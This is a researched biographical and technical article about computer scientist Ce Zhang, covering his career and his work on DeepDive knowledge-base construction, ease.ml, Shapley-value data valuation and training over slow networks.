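# Ce Zhang: from a Wisconsin PhD to Together AI

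## Posts, teachers and honors

Ce Zhang is a computer scientist who builds systems that let people without specialist training use machine learning. He co-founded Together AI, which runs a cloud computing service for AI models, and is its chief technology officer. He is also an associate professor at the University of Chicago. Earlier he led the DS3Lab research group at ETH Zurich in Switzerland. As a doctoral student he built DeepDive, a system that fills databases with facts from scientific papers and other text.

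His career matters to AI mainly because of open models, whose trained weights anyone can download. But running a large model takes expensive chips and a lot of engineering, and training one takes far more of both. Together AI sells access to the chips and the engineering. According to AI Engineer's *Agents at Scale* (2026), developers can call open models on demand, adapt them to their own data and take the adapted weights away, or rent clusters of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, for their own training runs. In July 2026 the company reported more than one million developers and thousands of paying customers. It also raised $800 million that month, according to Deutscher's *Together AI raises $800M to grow its AI-optimized public cloud* (2026). AI Engineer gives the valuation as $8.3 billion.

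A few terms recur in Zhang's work. A data system is software that stores information and answers questions about it. When someone asks for every customer who ordered last month, the system works out where to look and in what order. A machine learning model is a program whose behavior comes from numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts using examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. A spam filter, for example, learns from mail that people have already sorted. A foundation model is a large model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Common Crawl's *Percy Liang* credits that name to Liang, a Stanford professor who co-founded Together AI with Zhang.

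Zhang came to machine learning from data systems, and this shows in how he describes his interests. In *About Me*, he says he is interested in the "fundamental tension between data, model, computation and infrastructure" and wants platforms that are "declaratively scalable". In a declarative system, the user states the result they want and the software works out how to compute it. Databases have worked this way for decades, unlike most machine learning.

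### Beijing, Wisconsin and Stanford

Zhang earned his bachelor's degree at Peking University, where Bin Cui advised him. He then did a PhD in computer sciences at the University of Wisconsin–Madison under Christopher Ré, who also supervised the postdoctoral year that followed. In 2022, Zhang and Ré were among the four founders of Together AI.

Ré left Wisconsin for Stanford halfway through Zhang's doctorate, but Zhang stayed enrolled at Wisconsin. In his dissertation, *DeepDive*, Zhang (2015) thanks the Wisconsin computer scientists Jude Shavlik and Miron Livny for seeing him through "all the paperwork and payments" that followed, and writes that he could not have continued the PhD without them. Shavlik also chaired his examining committee. Livny led the university's Center for High Throughput Computing, which supplied millions of machine hours for the datasets that the DeepDive team released.

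Ré remained Zhang's scientific adviser, from a distance except when Zhang visited. *Prof Ce Zhang*, a profile from BRCCH, a research center Zhang later worked with in Switzerland, describes him as "round-tripping" between Wisconsin and Stanford to finish the degree. In his dissertation, Zhang describes Ré's "completely honest criticisms and feedback" as the most valuable thing an adviser can give, and calls Ré the role model he means to follow. He also names less senior teachers. Feng Niu mentored him in his early years at Wisconsin, and Victor Bittorf got him interested in modern hardware. Zhang returned to that subject when he began to work on large-scale training.

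Zhang passed his final oral examination on August 13, 2015. Three of the five examiners were computer scientists: Shavlik, Ré (by then at Stanford) and Jeffrey Naughton. The other two were David Page, from biostatistics and medical informatics, and Shanan Peters, a geoscientist. Peters was there because he was DeepDive's first user and had spent three years working with the team before it settled on the system's final design. Two programs of DARPA, the US defense research agency, helped fund the work, as did the National Science Foundation through EarthCube, its program for the earth sciences.

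Zhang then spent about a year as a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, again with Ré. By February 2016 he was giving talks on DeepDive, and that month Georgia Tech's *DeepDive* (2016) described him as a Stanford postdoc whose system was already used in paleobiology, genomics and work against human trafficking.

### Zurich and Together AI

ETH Zurich then hired him as an assistant professor and later promoted him to associate professor. While there, he also co-founded companies. One of them, Modulos (2020), announced in October 2020 that he was a core member of the university's new AI center, which opened with 29 professors.

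Together AI followed in June 2022, according to Contrary Research's *Together AI*. Vipul Ved Prakash became chief executive and Zhang CTO, with Liang and Ré as the other founders. Zhang kept his university post after co-founding the company. A speaker biography that Snorkel AI published, apparently in 2023, lists him as both CTO of Together and associate professor at ETH. DistributedML's slightly later *Ce Zhang* puts ETH in the past and calls him an "incoming" professor at Chicago, still with the CTO title.

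The exact months are less certain than the order. The only month-by-month list is in The Org's *Ce Zhang*, a profile on a site that aggregates information about company staff:

| Post | Dates on The Org | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Research assistant, Wisconsin | January 2011 – August 2015 | Final examination on August 13, 2015 |
| Postdoc, Stanford | August 2015 – June 2016 | Georgia Tech talk, February 2016 |
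| Assistant, then associate professor, ETH Zurich | July 2016 – July 2023 | Order of posts only |
| Co-founder and CTO, Together AI | from June 2022 | Contrary Research has the same month |
| Associate professor, Chicago | from June 2024 | University announced "Summer of 2024" |

Most of this holds up where it can be checked. No university record confirms the two ETH months, so they are best treated as approximate. Even The Org does not give the date of his promotion at ETH.

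### Chicago, and whether he is still CTO

The University of Chicago announced Zhang as one of nine new computer science faculty arriving over two academic years. He was to start in the summer of 2024. The undated announcement describes arrivals in July 2023 as still to come, so it almost certainly dates from the first half of that year. His title is Neubauer Associate Professor, a named position, and the university's data science profile lists his fields as computer science and data science.

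Zhang took on students quickly at the University of Chicago. In April 2025, Zongze Li's personal page listed Zhang as adviser and said Li was in the first year of a PhD. Li must therefore have begun in the 2024–25 academic year, the first that Zhang could have taught there. Li works on making AI applications run faster by changing systems and hardware. The university now lists both Yanjing Li and Zhang as Li's advisers, so the joint arrangement may have come later. The other student with a department profile is Jingyu, who took a master's degree at ETH Zurich and spent a year at Meta AI working on language models for code and long texts. Jingyu studies systems for inference, the running of a trained model to produce answers, and is also a student researcher at Together AI, according to the university.

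Public sources conflict on whether Zhang still works at Together. According to his University of Chicago profile, he "spent his time as the CTO of Together" before joining the department. A longer University of Chicago introduction of new faculty also lists the post among the things he did before he arrived. Those pages alone would suggest that he left the company in 2024.

That conclusion is almost certainly wrong. The University of Chicago announced in 2023 that, over the coming year, Zhang "will spend his time as the CTO of Together" and work on its decentralized cloud for AI. The profile has the same sentence with the verb changed. Somebody at the university seems to have updated the tense when he arrived, without checking whether the job had ended. The profile also still has the phrase "decentralized cloud", although the company now advertises an "AI Native Cloud".

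More recent sources from the company's side all suggest the opposite. Zhang's *Bio* lists both posts as current, as does The AI Conference's *Ce Zhang*, a speaker page for a panel on AI and search that Together AI (2025) dates to September 17–18, 2025. For the MLSys conference in May 2026, Together AI (2026) listed him as "Founder & CTO" on two research papers, one about speeding up a stage of training and the other about generating text faster with a language model. Together AI's *About us* listed him with the same title in June 2026.

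The latest source is AI Engineer's page, which lists Prakash as chief executive and Zhang as CTO. It mentions the July 2026 funding round, so it dates from that month or later. AI Engineer warns that its affiliations come from event listings and may be out of date, so the page is weak evidence on its own. Together with the company's pages from May and June, however, it shows that Zhang was still CTO in the summer of 2026, two years after he joined Chicago.

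Neither the university nor the company explains on these pages how Zhang divides his time between them. The faculty introduction lists courses for five of the six newcomers it covers, such as advanced operating systems for Kexin Pei, but none for Zhang. He may have been on leave, held a part-time appointment, or not been teaching that term. The two doctoral students are better evidence that the professorship involves real work.

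### Honors and other roles

Zhang's best-documented prize is the Best Paper Award he won in 2014, while still a doctoral student, at SIGMOD, one of the main database conferences. According to his speaker biography from MLconf, a machine learning conference, the award was for "joint work on feature selection". Feature selection means deciding which columns of a dataset a model should learn from, and analysts usually do it by trial and error. Zhang's system, Columbus, speeds up the repeated trials by reusing earlier results. He developed it with Arun Kumar, whom he credits in his dissertation.

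Zhang's biographies differ on how much credit he gets. According to Georgia Tech's, he led both the research that won the SIGMOD prize and the Stanford team whose DeepDive-based system came first in the 2014 slot-filling evaluation of TAC-KBP, a contest in which programs read text and fill in missing facts about people and organizations. The MLconf version, otherwise nearly the same, calls him "a member" of that team. BRCCH says only that he "contributed to" the work behind his SIGMOD awards. The more modest wording is safer, and it fits his dissertation, which opens by listing more than twenty collaborators and stating that the research would not have been possible without them.

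The Georgia Tech biography adds an invitation to a special issue for the best papers of VLDB 2015, another leading database conference. It does not mention the SIGMOD Research Highlight Award, which BRCCH lists for him as an assistant professor, so Zhang probably received that award, or at least began to list it, between early 2016 and his promotion at ETH. His biographies give neither the year nor the paper. My guess from the timing is that the award was for research from the DeepDive years, in which case he would have shared it with several members of that team.

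His other two honors, a Google Focused Research Award and a Starting Grant from the European Research Council (ERC), fund future research. Chicago's pages call the second "an ERC grant", while INSAIT's *Prof. Ce Zhang* gives its full name. No biography gives a year or project title for either. He had both by 2023, when Chicago listed them in announcing his appointment. The ERC meant Starting Grants for people roughly two to seven years past the PhD, a window that opened for Zhang in 2017, so he must have received his while in Zurich.

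The biographies also mention coverage in *Science*, *Nature*, *The Atlantic*, *WIRED* and *Quanta Magazine*. The *Nature* article featured PaleoDeepDive, the version of DeepDive for paleontologists, but the subjects of the other articles are unclear.

Outside his main posts, Zhang is co-editor-in-chief of DMLR, a journal of data-centric machine learning research and a sister publication of the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. He already held this position when Chicago announced his appointment. Data-centric research tries to improve a model by improving its training data, for instance by finding wrong labels or choosing better examples, without changing the model's design. Zhang also mentors PhD students at INSAIT, a computer science and AI institute in Sofia, Bulgaria.

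## Building databases from text: DeepDive

Paleontologists have described fossils in print for about four centuries. Tracing how the diversity of life rose and fell requires gathering those descriptions in one place, and the Paleobiology Database is one of the largest attempts to do so. According to Zhang's dissertation, more than 380 scientists put about nine person-years into it (a later chapter gives more than 300 scientists and nearly ten years). They recorded 1.17 million fossil occurrences, each a kind of fossil at a known place and time, mostly from some 40,000 publications, but had not covered most of the literature.

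Such a database, called a knowledge base, stores facts as rows in tables. One table might list which rock formation each fossil came from. DeepDive creates these rows automatically from text, tables and images, a task called knowledge base construction. Zhang wanted geologists and biologists to be able to use DeepDive by stating what they know about their subject, without choosing algorithms or worrying about speed.

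### How a DeepDive program works

One of Zhang's examples is a sentence from a journal article: "The Namurian Tsingyuan Formation from Ningxia, China, is divided into three members." A geologist learns from it that a body of rock called the Tsingyuan Formation lies in Ningxia and dates from the Namurian, which lasted from 326 to 313 million years ago.

DeepDive starts by collecting more candidate facts than it will keep. The user writes a short rule that proposes candidates, for example by pairing every formation with every time interval named in the same sentence. Many candidates will be wrong, but later steps can reject them. However, DeepDive can never extract a fact that no rule proposes.

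The user then attaches features, which are clues about whether a candidate is true. In the Tsingyuan sentence, one clue is the grammatical link between "Namurian" and the formation's name. In a table, a clue might be that two names share a row. If a program is looking for married couples, "and his wife" between two names is strong evidence and "met" is weak. The user only has to write the code that pulls out the phrase. DeepDive learns how much weight to give each phrase and uses that weight wherever the phrase occurs.

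To learn those weights, DeepDive needs examples with known answers. People can label them by hand, but this is slow and expensive. Zhang relied mostly on distant supervision, which takes the labels from an existing, incomplete database. Suppose the database dates the Tsingyuan Formation to the Namurian. Every candidate that gives the formation an overlapping age, such as the Silesian, becomes a positive example, and every candidate that gives it a non-overlapping age becomes a negative one. The method works only if most of these labels are right. Some are wrong because a sentence can mention a formation and an age without connecting them.

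DeepDive next builds a factor graph, a network that connects the candidates to the evidence about them. Each candidate is a variable that can be true or false. Each factor is a piece of evidence or a rule that applies to one or more variables, and its weight measures how strongly it counts. Factors can also express general knowledge, such as the rule in PaleoDeepDive, the version for paleontology, that a single formation is unlikely to span more than 200 million years. Such a rule can be useful even if it has exceptions, because it only shifts the odds.

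A possible world is one complete assignment of true or false to all the candidates. If W(I) is the sum of the factor weights that count in world I, the probability of that world is

Pr(I) = exp(W(I)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(W(J)) over every possible world J. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one.

In an invented example, the only candidate fact is that a certain fossil came from a certain formation. One factor, with weight 1.5, reflects the phrase "collected from" between the two names. Another, with weight −0.5, reflects that the names are far apart on the page. Each counts only if the fact is true, so the total weight is 1 in the world where it is true and 0 in the world where it is false. The probability that the fact is true is therefore e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰), or 1/(1 + e⁻¹), which is about 0.73.

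Zhang's own definition differs slightly in that it adds a rule's weight when the rule's conclusion is true and subtracts it when the conclusion is false. With the same two weights, and each rule applying once at full strength, the probability would be about 0.88. DeepDive also lets the user choose how repeated evidence adds up. Zhang gives the example of a million statements for a fact and 999,900 against it. If every statement counts equally, the surplus of 100 makes the fact practically certain. If DeepDive uses the logarithm of each count instead, the probability stays near 0.5, which is more sensible when the surplus could be noise. Zhang found the logarithmic version more suitable in many applications.

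DeepDive learns the weights by adjusting them to make the labels it already has as probable as possible. It then uses Gibbs sampling to estimate a probability for every other candidate. It cannot calculate these probabilities exactly because the number of possible worlds doubles with each candidate added. The sampler starts from a random assignment and goes through the variables one at a time. For each variable, it computes the probability of "true" given the current values of the variables that share a factor with it, then draws a new value with that probability. After many passes, DeepDive estimates a fact's probability as the share of passes in which it was true. The invented fossil fact would be true in about 73 passes out of 100. Users typically keep only facts with a probability above a high threshold, such as 0.95.

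The first output is rarely good enough, and much of the user's work goes into correcting it. In *Extracting Databases from Dark Data with DeepDive*, a 2016 overview of the system, Zhang, Shin and colleagues admit that when accuracy is low, "even the best of us flail aimlessly". They recommend a fixed routine. The user first checks that the probabilities are accurate, so that about 95% of the facts rated at 0.95 are correct. The user then examines individual errors. If DeepDive missed a fact, perhaps no rule picked it out as a candidate, or its features were absent or had too little weight. If DeepDive accepted a false one, the usual cause is a shortage of negative examples, and another distant supervision rule may fix it. The user studies errors in one set of documents and measures accuracy on another, to avoid writing rules that work only on the errors already seen.

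This routine depends on features that a person can read, so the team rejected the opaque features of deep learning. According to *Machine Knowledge* (2020), a survey of the field, the declarative interface makes DeepDive easier to use, but building a high-quality knowledge base still takes substantial effort to configure, train and tune the system.

### PaleoDeepDive against the human-built database

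Zhang ran PaleoDeepDive on 11,782 documents that the Paleobiology Database's volunteers had also used, and on a larger collection of about 280,000, which produced 539,382 fossil occurrences. He compared PaleoDeepDive's database with the volunteers' on the smaller set, so the results below are weak evidence of its accuracy on the other documents.

In the first blind test, the team drew 100 facts from each database, shuffled them into one list and checked each against its source document. PaleoDeepDive was at least 92% accurate for every type of fact, which matched or beat the human-compiled database. The dissertation does not name the people who did the checking. With only 100 facts from each database, a gap of a few percentage points could easily be due to chance.

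In the second test, which drew on outside knowledge, eight scientists judged 481 taxonomic facts from five documents without being told which database each fact came from. Some were more invested in the Paleobiology Database than others. On average they found errors in 10% of PaleoDeepDive's facts and 14% of the human ones, with standard deviations of 6 and 5 points. This is good evidence that the two were comparable on those documents, but not that the machine was better. PaleoDeepDive also had an easier job, since it handled only opinions that one group belongs to another or that two names refer to the same group, which make up about 95% of the opinions in the human database. Neither blind test measured how many facts PaleoDeepDive had missed.

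Zhang also compared the history of life that each database implies. He divided about the past 500 million years into 52 intervals and counted the genera alive in each. The changes from one interval to the next had a rank correlation of 0.83 between the databases, where 1 would mean the changes ranked in the same order in both. For 6,708 genera that appear in both, the median difference in the dates of first and last appearance was zero. But Zhang points out that curves built from so many genera can change little even when many individual facts contain random errors. Close agreement may mean only that the signal in the literature is strong.

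PaleoDeepDive took its training labels from the same human database it was compared with, so the comparison could have been circular. Zhang tested this by taking labels from random fractions of the database. With 1% of it, the correlation fell only from 0.79 to 0.76, and with 0.1% it was still 0.68, so PaleoDeepDive was not just copying the database's answers. However, the full database may still have influenced the results, because Zhang kept the rules that the team had refined while it had access to all the data, as he acknowledges for a related experiment.

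The human database is not a perfect standard either. About half of its fossil ages do not appear in the papers it cites for them, because volunteers looked up better dates elsewhere. PaleoDeepDive lost facts when software misread scanned tables, and it ignored fossils from papers that named no formal rock unit. Such papers are more common for recent periods.

### The 2014 slot-filling contest

TAC-KBP, the contest that the Stanford team won with DeepDive, was a more independent test. For each name it received, a program had to find facts such as a spouse, an employer or a founding date, along with supporting text. The contest covered 41 types of fact, and 18 teams made 65 submissions.

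The judges worked for the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania. Ellis, Getman and Strassel report in *Overview of Linguistic Resource for the TAC KBP 2014 Evaluations* that judges first had to score at least 90% on a screening test. They then assessed the pooled answers from all the systems, along with answers that the consortium's annotators had found in up to two hours of searching per name. An answer counted as correct only if the text supported it.

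The team placed first, though its accuracy was not high. Zhang analyzed one of its two submissions, which proposed 509 facts, 276 of them correct, for a precision of 54%. Its recall, the share of the known correct answers that it found, was 27%. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 36%, compared with 70% for the human annotators.

The ranking also cannot show how much DeepDive itself contributed to the win. The team combined the output of three grammar parsers, after finding that parsing mistakes caused 31% of the missed facts in one version. Zhang also spent two days labeling 100,000 features by hand, at up to one per second, as good or bad signs of a relation. Another team with the same labels might have done as well using different software. Still, the approach remained competitive. *Knowledge Base Population using Semantic Label Propagation* (2015), by a competing team,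 reports that one of the top entries in 2015 also used a DeepDive-like system.

### Making it fast enough to use

A slow system would have made the correction loop impractical. One pass of the contest program took about seven hours: three to propose candidates and extract features, one to label examples, and three to learn and estimate probabilities. PaleoDeepDive's larger run had 292 million variables and 309 million factors. Ordinary databases could already handle the first two stages efficiently, so Zhang concentrated on the third.

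Elementary, his first system for this, runs Gibbs sampling on factor graphs too large for a computer's main memory. Reading from disk is slow, and the sampler jumps around the graph in random order, so Zhang borrowed three old techniques from databases: storing some combined results in advance, placing related data together on disk, and choosing what to keep in memory. Better placement alone sped up sampling by up to ten times, while the theoretically best rule for what to keep in memory improved on standard rules by only 5–10%. A poor combination of choices could make sampling almost 100 times slower. He tested the system on graphs of up to 0.9 terabytes, using one machine with 128 gigabytes of memory.

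DimmWitted is for problems that do fit in memory. On a machine with several processors, each can reach its own part of the memory faster than the others' parts. DimmWitted therefore has to choose how many copies of the model and the data to keep, and which processor works on which. More copies mean less waiting for distant memory, but the model copies then have to be reconciled. Elementary and DimmWitted each sped up some workloads by more than 100 times.

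Incremental execution also saves time. When a user changes one rule, most of the previous run is still valid, so DeepDive reuses what it can. Databases have long done this for ordinary queries, but the statistical stage needed new methods, which the team published in *Incremental Knowledge Base Construction Using DeepDive* (2015). Columbus, the prize-winning system for feature selection, applied the same idea to an analyst's repeated trials. It estimates how much computation several ways of running them would take and picks one. Zhang reports that these two projects sped up real workloads by up to another factor of 100.

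### Who did what, and what became of it

DeepDive was a team project from the start. Feng Niu was the first author of the 2012 paper that demonstrated it on web pages, with Zhang, Ré and Jude Shavlik as co-authors. Ré supervised the research and was a co-author throughout. Shanan Peters supplied the paleontological problem and helped the team learn what a scientist needed from the software. By 2015, Jaeho Shin and Michael Cafarella, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, were helping to manage the team. Shin also worked with Feiran Wang and Sen Wu on incremental execution.

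Zhang was clearly one of DeepDive's main builders, though not its sole inventor. His own contribution is easiest to see in the systems underneath it. In his dissertation, he credits Victor Bittorf as co-developer of DimmWitted and Arun Kumar as co-developer of Columbus, but names no one else for Elementary. He was also the first author of the 2016 overview, and his dissertation is the fullest account of how DeepDive's parts fit together.

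By 2017 the team had stopped active development of DeepDive and put it into maintenance mode. Its successor, Snorkel, came from Ré's group at Stanford, which kept the idea of labeling examples automatically and made it central to the new system. Users write small programs that label data and can then train any model on the result, including the deep learning models that DeepDive had avoided.

The work also led to a company, Lattice Data, which Apple bought in 2017. The 2016 overview lists Niu at Lattice Data but Zhang at Stanford, so it gives no evidence that Zhang had a role in the company. He was about to leave for Zurich.

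## Easier machine learning and training over slow networks: the ETH Zurich years

At ETH Zurich, Zhang's group, the DS3Lab, ran computers for scientists in other departments and tried to help them use machine learning. Much of its research grew out of problems that came up in this work. DeepDive had let users do one kind of task without choosing algorithms, and the group now wanted to do the same for neural networks. It also studied which data a model should learn from and how to train a model on machines far apart.

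### ease.ml: machine learning for scientists

In January 2016 a group of astrophysicists began using TensorFlow, Google's software for building neural networks. By September, when they started working with Zhang, they had filled more than 300 pages of a Slack channel with their problems. Zhang, Wu and Li went through that log in their 2017 paper *An Overreaction to the Broken Machine Learning Abstraction*. The scientists had their data ready on January 27 but did not complete a run until March 2, and its accuracy was barely better than guessing. Their images were larger than standard networks are designed for, so TensorFlow ran out of memory without giving a helpful error message, and they lost a week finding out why. They also designed their own network instead of starting from a standard one.

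Hours of TensorFlow lessons did not help much. Zhang and his co-authors decided that scientists should not have to make most of these choices, and set out to build something as simple to use as linear regression.

The result was ease.ml, described in *Ease.ml* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2017). The user states the sizes of the input and output and supplies examples. To sort color photos of 256 by 256 pixels into three classes, a user writes that the input is [256, 256, 3] and the output is [3], then uploads labeled photos. ease.ml compares these shapes with a list of templates, finds eight standard image networks that fit, and trains them one after another. Whenever the user asks for a prediction, it uses the best model so far. More than 70% of the users' applications fitted this scheme.

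Sharing the machines was harder. More than ten research groups used the lab's 24 GPUs. At first they booked time in a shared Google Calendar, but this became chaotic in less than two weeks. The lab then installed Slurm, a standard program for queuing jobs. Slurm prevented conflicts between users but did not assess whether a job was worth running. One user spent a week on five GPUs trying to improve a model that was already 99% accurate.

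ease.ml therefore divides computing time so as to minimize total regret. A user's regret is the gap between the best accuracy that any candidate model could reach on their data and the accuracy of the model they have now. Total regret adds up these gaps over all users and all rounds of training, and counts longer rounds more heavily. Users who are waiting add to it too.

Li and colleagues give an example with two users who could each reach a score of 100. ease.ml serves the first user, whose new model scores 90. The gaps are now 10 and 100, because the second user has no model yet. If ease.ml serves the first user again and reaches 95, the gaps in the second round are 5 and 100, and the total over both rounds is 215. If it serves the second user instead and reaches 70, the gaps are 10 and 30, and the total is 150.

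In practice nobody knows the best possible score in advance, so ease.ml estimates it. It uses results on other users' data to predict a likely accuracy for each untried model, with a margin of uncertainty. For each user it picks the model with the highest optimistic estimate, which is the likely accuracy plus a bonus for uncertainty that is smaller for models that take long to train. It then serves a user whose optimistic estimate is far above the accuracy they already have, because comparing accuracies directly would favor people with easy data. If ease.ml makes no progress for ten rounds while considering the same users, it switches to serving users in turn.

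The team tested this on the logs of 22 users who had trained image classifiers. Before ease.ml, most users had tried the most cited or the most recent network first. Compared with the better of those habits, ease.ml was up to 9.8 times faster at cutting the average accuracy gap from 0.1 to 0.02. But the speedup fell to at most 1.9 times when the researchers ignored training time and gave the competing schedulers the same statistical method for picking models. So much of the larger speedup came from taking training time into account and from comparison with weaker methods, and only part came from how ease.ml chose which user to serve next. ease.ml also treated all the GPUs as one device and could not handle deadlines.

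By January 2021 the group had come to see the problem differently. Aguilar, Dao and colleagues, in *Ease.ML*, argue that good tools now exist for most parts of the job, and that non-experts get stuck because they cannot tell which one to use next. Their new version guides the user through eight steps:

1. Read in the data and expand it automatically.
2. Estimate the best accuracy that any model could reach with it.
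3. If that is too low, list the examples most worth cleaning.
4. List the unlabeled examples most worth labeling.
5. Train models, and retrain when a new type of model appears.
6. Check each one against the user's conditions, such as beating the old model by at least 5%.
7. Pick the best model for fresh data, using as few new labels as possible.
8. Use the model's mistakes to recommend what to fix.

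In the second step, people who had very noisy data but hoped for more than 90% accuracy were told to improve the data before paying for an expensive search. The eighth step did not yet have its own component. The whole process aimed at accuracy and did not measure fairness or robustness. Aguilar and colleagues describe a prototype but do not report testing whether people who follow all eight steps get better models.

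One of their co-authors is Kevin Schawinski of Modulos, the lab's spin-off company. He is almost certainly the "Kevin" whose Slack log started the project, since he led the group's first paper on galaxy images.

### Which training data help, and which do harm

Ease.ML needs a measure of how much each example is worth to tell a user which ones to label. The group used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the gains of a joint effort, which it had first studied as a way of paying people for data. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) begins with the question "How much is my data worth?" *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, also from 2019, describes a clinical trial at Stanford Hospital in which patients upload encrypted medical records, a buyer pays to train a model on them, and someone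 has to divide the money.

Imagine that the training examples join the training set one at a time. Each gets credit for the change in accuracy when it joins, which depends on which examples are already there. An example's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order:

sᵢ = (1/N!) × Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

Here N is the number of examples, the sum runs over all N! orders, P is the set of examples that come before i in each order, and v is the accuracy of a model trained on a given set.

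In an invented case with two examples, A and B, accuracy is 0 with no data, 0.5 with A alone, 0.7 with B alone and 0.8 with both. If A is added first, it adds 0.5 and B adds the remaining 0.3. If B is added first, it adds 0.7 and A adds 0.1. The averages are 0.3 for A and 0.5 for B.

The two values add up to 0.8, the accuracy with both examples, so the rule divides exactly the whole gain. It also gives equal shares to examples that contribute equally, and nothing to an example that never changes the result. When a model has several uses, the values for each use add up. The Shapley value is the only rule with all these properties. A negative value means an example does harm on average, often because its label is wrong.

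However, an exact calculation takes a lot of computation, because it needs the accuracy for every subset of the data, and the number of subsets doubles with each added example. Thirty examples have more than a billion subsets, and each subset normally requires training another model.

The group found a shortcut for nearest-neighbor models, which classify a new photo by finding the K most similar photos in the training set and taking a vote among their labels. These models need no training, and an added example matters only if it is among the K closest. Jia and colleagues proved that this lets them compute every exact value from one list of training examples sorted by distance from a test photo. They start with the farthest of the N examples, which is worth 1/N if its label matches the test photo's and 0 if not. Each closer example has the same value as the next one farther out, unless exactly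 one of the two has the right label. In that case, the one with the right label is worth more by min(K, i)/(K × i), where i is the closer example's place in the list, counting from the closest.

Suppose K is 1 and there are three training photos, and only the middle one in distance from the test photo has the wrong label. The farthest is worth 1/3. The middle one is worth 1/2 less because its label is wrong, which makes its value −1/6. The nearest is worth 1 more than the middle one, or 5/6. The three values add up to 1 because the full training set classifies the test photo correctly. The nearest photo decides the label when all three are present, but the middle one still has a negative value because it would cause a mistake if the nearest were missing.

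This took about 11 seconds per test image with 1 million images and about 203 seconds with 10 million. An approximate version cut these times to about 3 and 44 seconds. Even the exact method was up to about 1,000 times faster than the usual approach of sampling random orders.

But the shortcut assumes that every neighbor's vote counts equally, that there is a test set with known labels, and that each contributor supplies a single example. If closer neighbors count for more, or contributors supply several examples, the exact calculation soon becomes impractical and the group goes back to sampling. The values also describe a nearest-neighbor model, which may not be the model the user wants to train.

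*Data Debugging with Shapley Importance over End-to-End Machine Learning Pipelines* (Karlaš, Dao and colleagues, 2022) uses the nearest-neighbor values as a stand-in for those of other models. Its system, DataScope, also handles the steps before training. For instance, a program might combine a sales table with a product table, so one wrong product entry can spoil many training examples. DataScope traces each training example back to the original rows and assigns values to those rows instead. It was up to 10,000 times faster than sampling, and about as good or better at finding the data to fix.

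In *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"*, Wang and Jia (2023) changed how the 2019 method scores a model and found mislabeled examples more reliably on most datasets. An example's value therefore depends partly on how the researcher chooses to score the model, which is a problem if people are paid according to that value. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) still cites both 2019 papers, along with a critique whose title describes a family of such methods as "arbitrary and gameable".

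### Training over slow networks

When several machines train one model together, each computes a gradient, the list of corrections to the model's parameters, from its own share of the data. The machines must combine their gradients before the next step. For a model with 6 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, a gradient takes up 96 gigabits, so a 1-gigabit-per-second link needs 96 seconds to send it once. Over 100,000 training steps, those transfers alone would take 111 days. Data centers avoid the problem with much faster links, which are expensive.

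In the usual setup of the time, a central server collected the gradients from all the machines, and its connection became a bottleneck. One remedy is to have the machines exchange data directly with each other. In *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2017) studied a method in which each machine keeps its own copy of the model, averages it with the copies of a few neighbors, and then applies its own gradient. In a ring, each machine exchanges data with only two others, however many machines are in the network.

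People had mostly seen decentralized training as a compromise for networks that could not support a central machine. The team proved that, over a long enough run, it needs about as much computation as the centralized method and puts much less traffic on the busiest machine. In tests with up to 112 GPUs, it was up to ten times faster on slow networks. However, each message is still as large as the whole model, and the model has to fit on every machine.

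Compressing the 12-gigabyte gradient from 16 bits per number to 4 would cut the time needed to send it to 24 seconds. Researchers already knew how to compress gradients. But when a model is too large for one machine, each machine holds some of the layers and must also send its intermediate results, called activations, to the machine with the next layers. Rounding activations coarsely distorts the gradients in ways that can ruin the training.

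*Fine-tuning Language Models over Slow Networks using Activation Quantization with Guarantees* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that compresses only the change in an example's activations since the model last saw that example. These changes shrink as training settles down, and so do the rounding errors. Two to four bits per number were enough for language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Training was up to 4.3 times faster, or up to 4.9 times with gradients compressed too, and the models were just as good. However, the machines have to store the old activations of every example, and the first pass through the data gets no compression. The method therefore suits fine-tuning, which goes over a small dataset repeatedly, better than training from scratch on text that the model sees only once.

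The remaining remedy is to keep heavy traffic off the slow links. In *Decentralized Training of Foundation Models in Heterogeneous Environments*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2022) wanted to use GPUs that sit idle around the world. They split a model into stages of consecutive layers and assigned each stage to a group of machines that work on different data. Machines exchange gradients within their group and pass activations between neighboring groups, so the problem is to decide which machines to put in each group.

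Their cost model starts from the time it takes to send c bytes over a link with delay α and bandwidth β, which is α + c/β. In a group of D machines, each one looks after 1/D of the gradient and trades pieces with all the others. The group has to wait for its slowest member, so its cost is

max over machines d of Σ 2 × (α + c/(D × β))

where the sum runs over d's links to the rest of the group, and the 2 covers sending and receiving. The groups exchange gradients at the same time, so only the slowest group counts. For the activations, the model pairs up the machines of two groups so that the slowest pair is as fast as possible. It then looks for the cheapest order in which to chain the groups together. This is a version of the traveling salesman problem, with groups in place of cities. The total cost is the gradient cost plus the activation cost.

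The scheduler can't check every arrangement because there are far too many, so it keeps a pool of good ones, combines pairs of them, tries small swaps and discards the worst. A fast link inside a group is largely wasted, because the group has to wait for its slowest link. The swaps therefore move one of the two machines on a fast link to another group, so that the link carries activations instead.

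The team tested this on the design of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in a version with 1.3 billion parameters. The GPUs were always real, but the networks were not:

| Setting | Speed between machines or sites | Network |
|---|---|---|
| One data center, standard rental | 25 gigabits per second | Real |
| One data center, cheaper spare machines | 10 | Real |
| Two data centers, Ohio and Virginia | 1.12 | Simulated |
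| Four US regions | 1.0–1.3 | Simulated |
| Eight regions on three continents | 0.3–1.3 | Simulated |
| Two US clusters rented from FluidStack | about 3.8 | Real |

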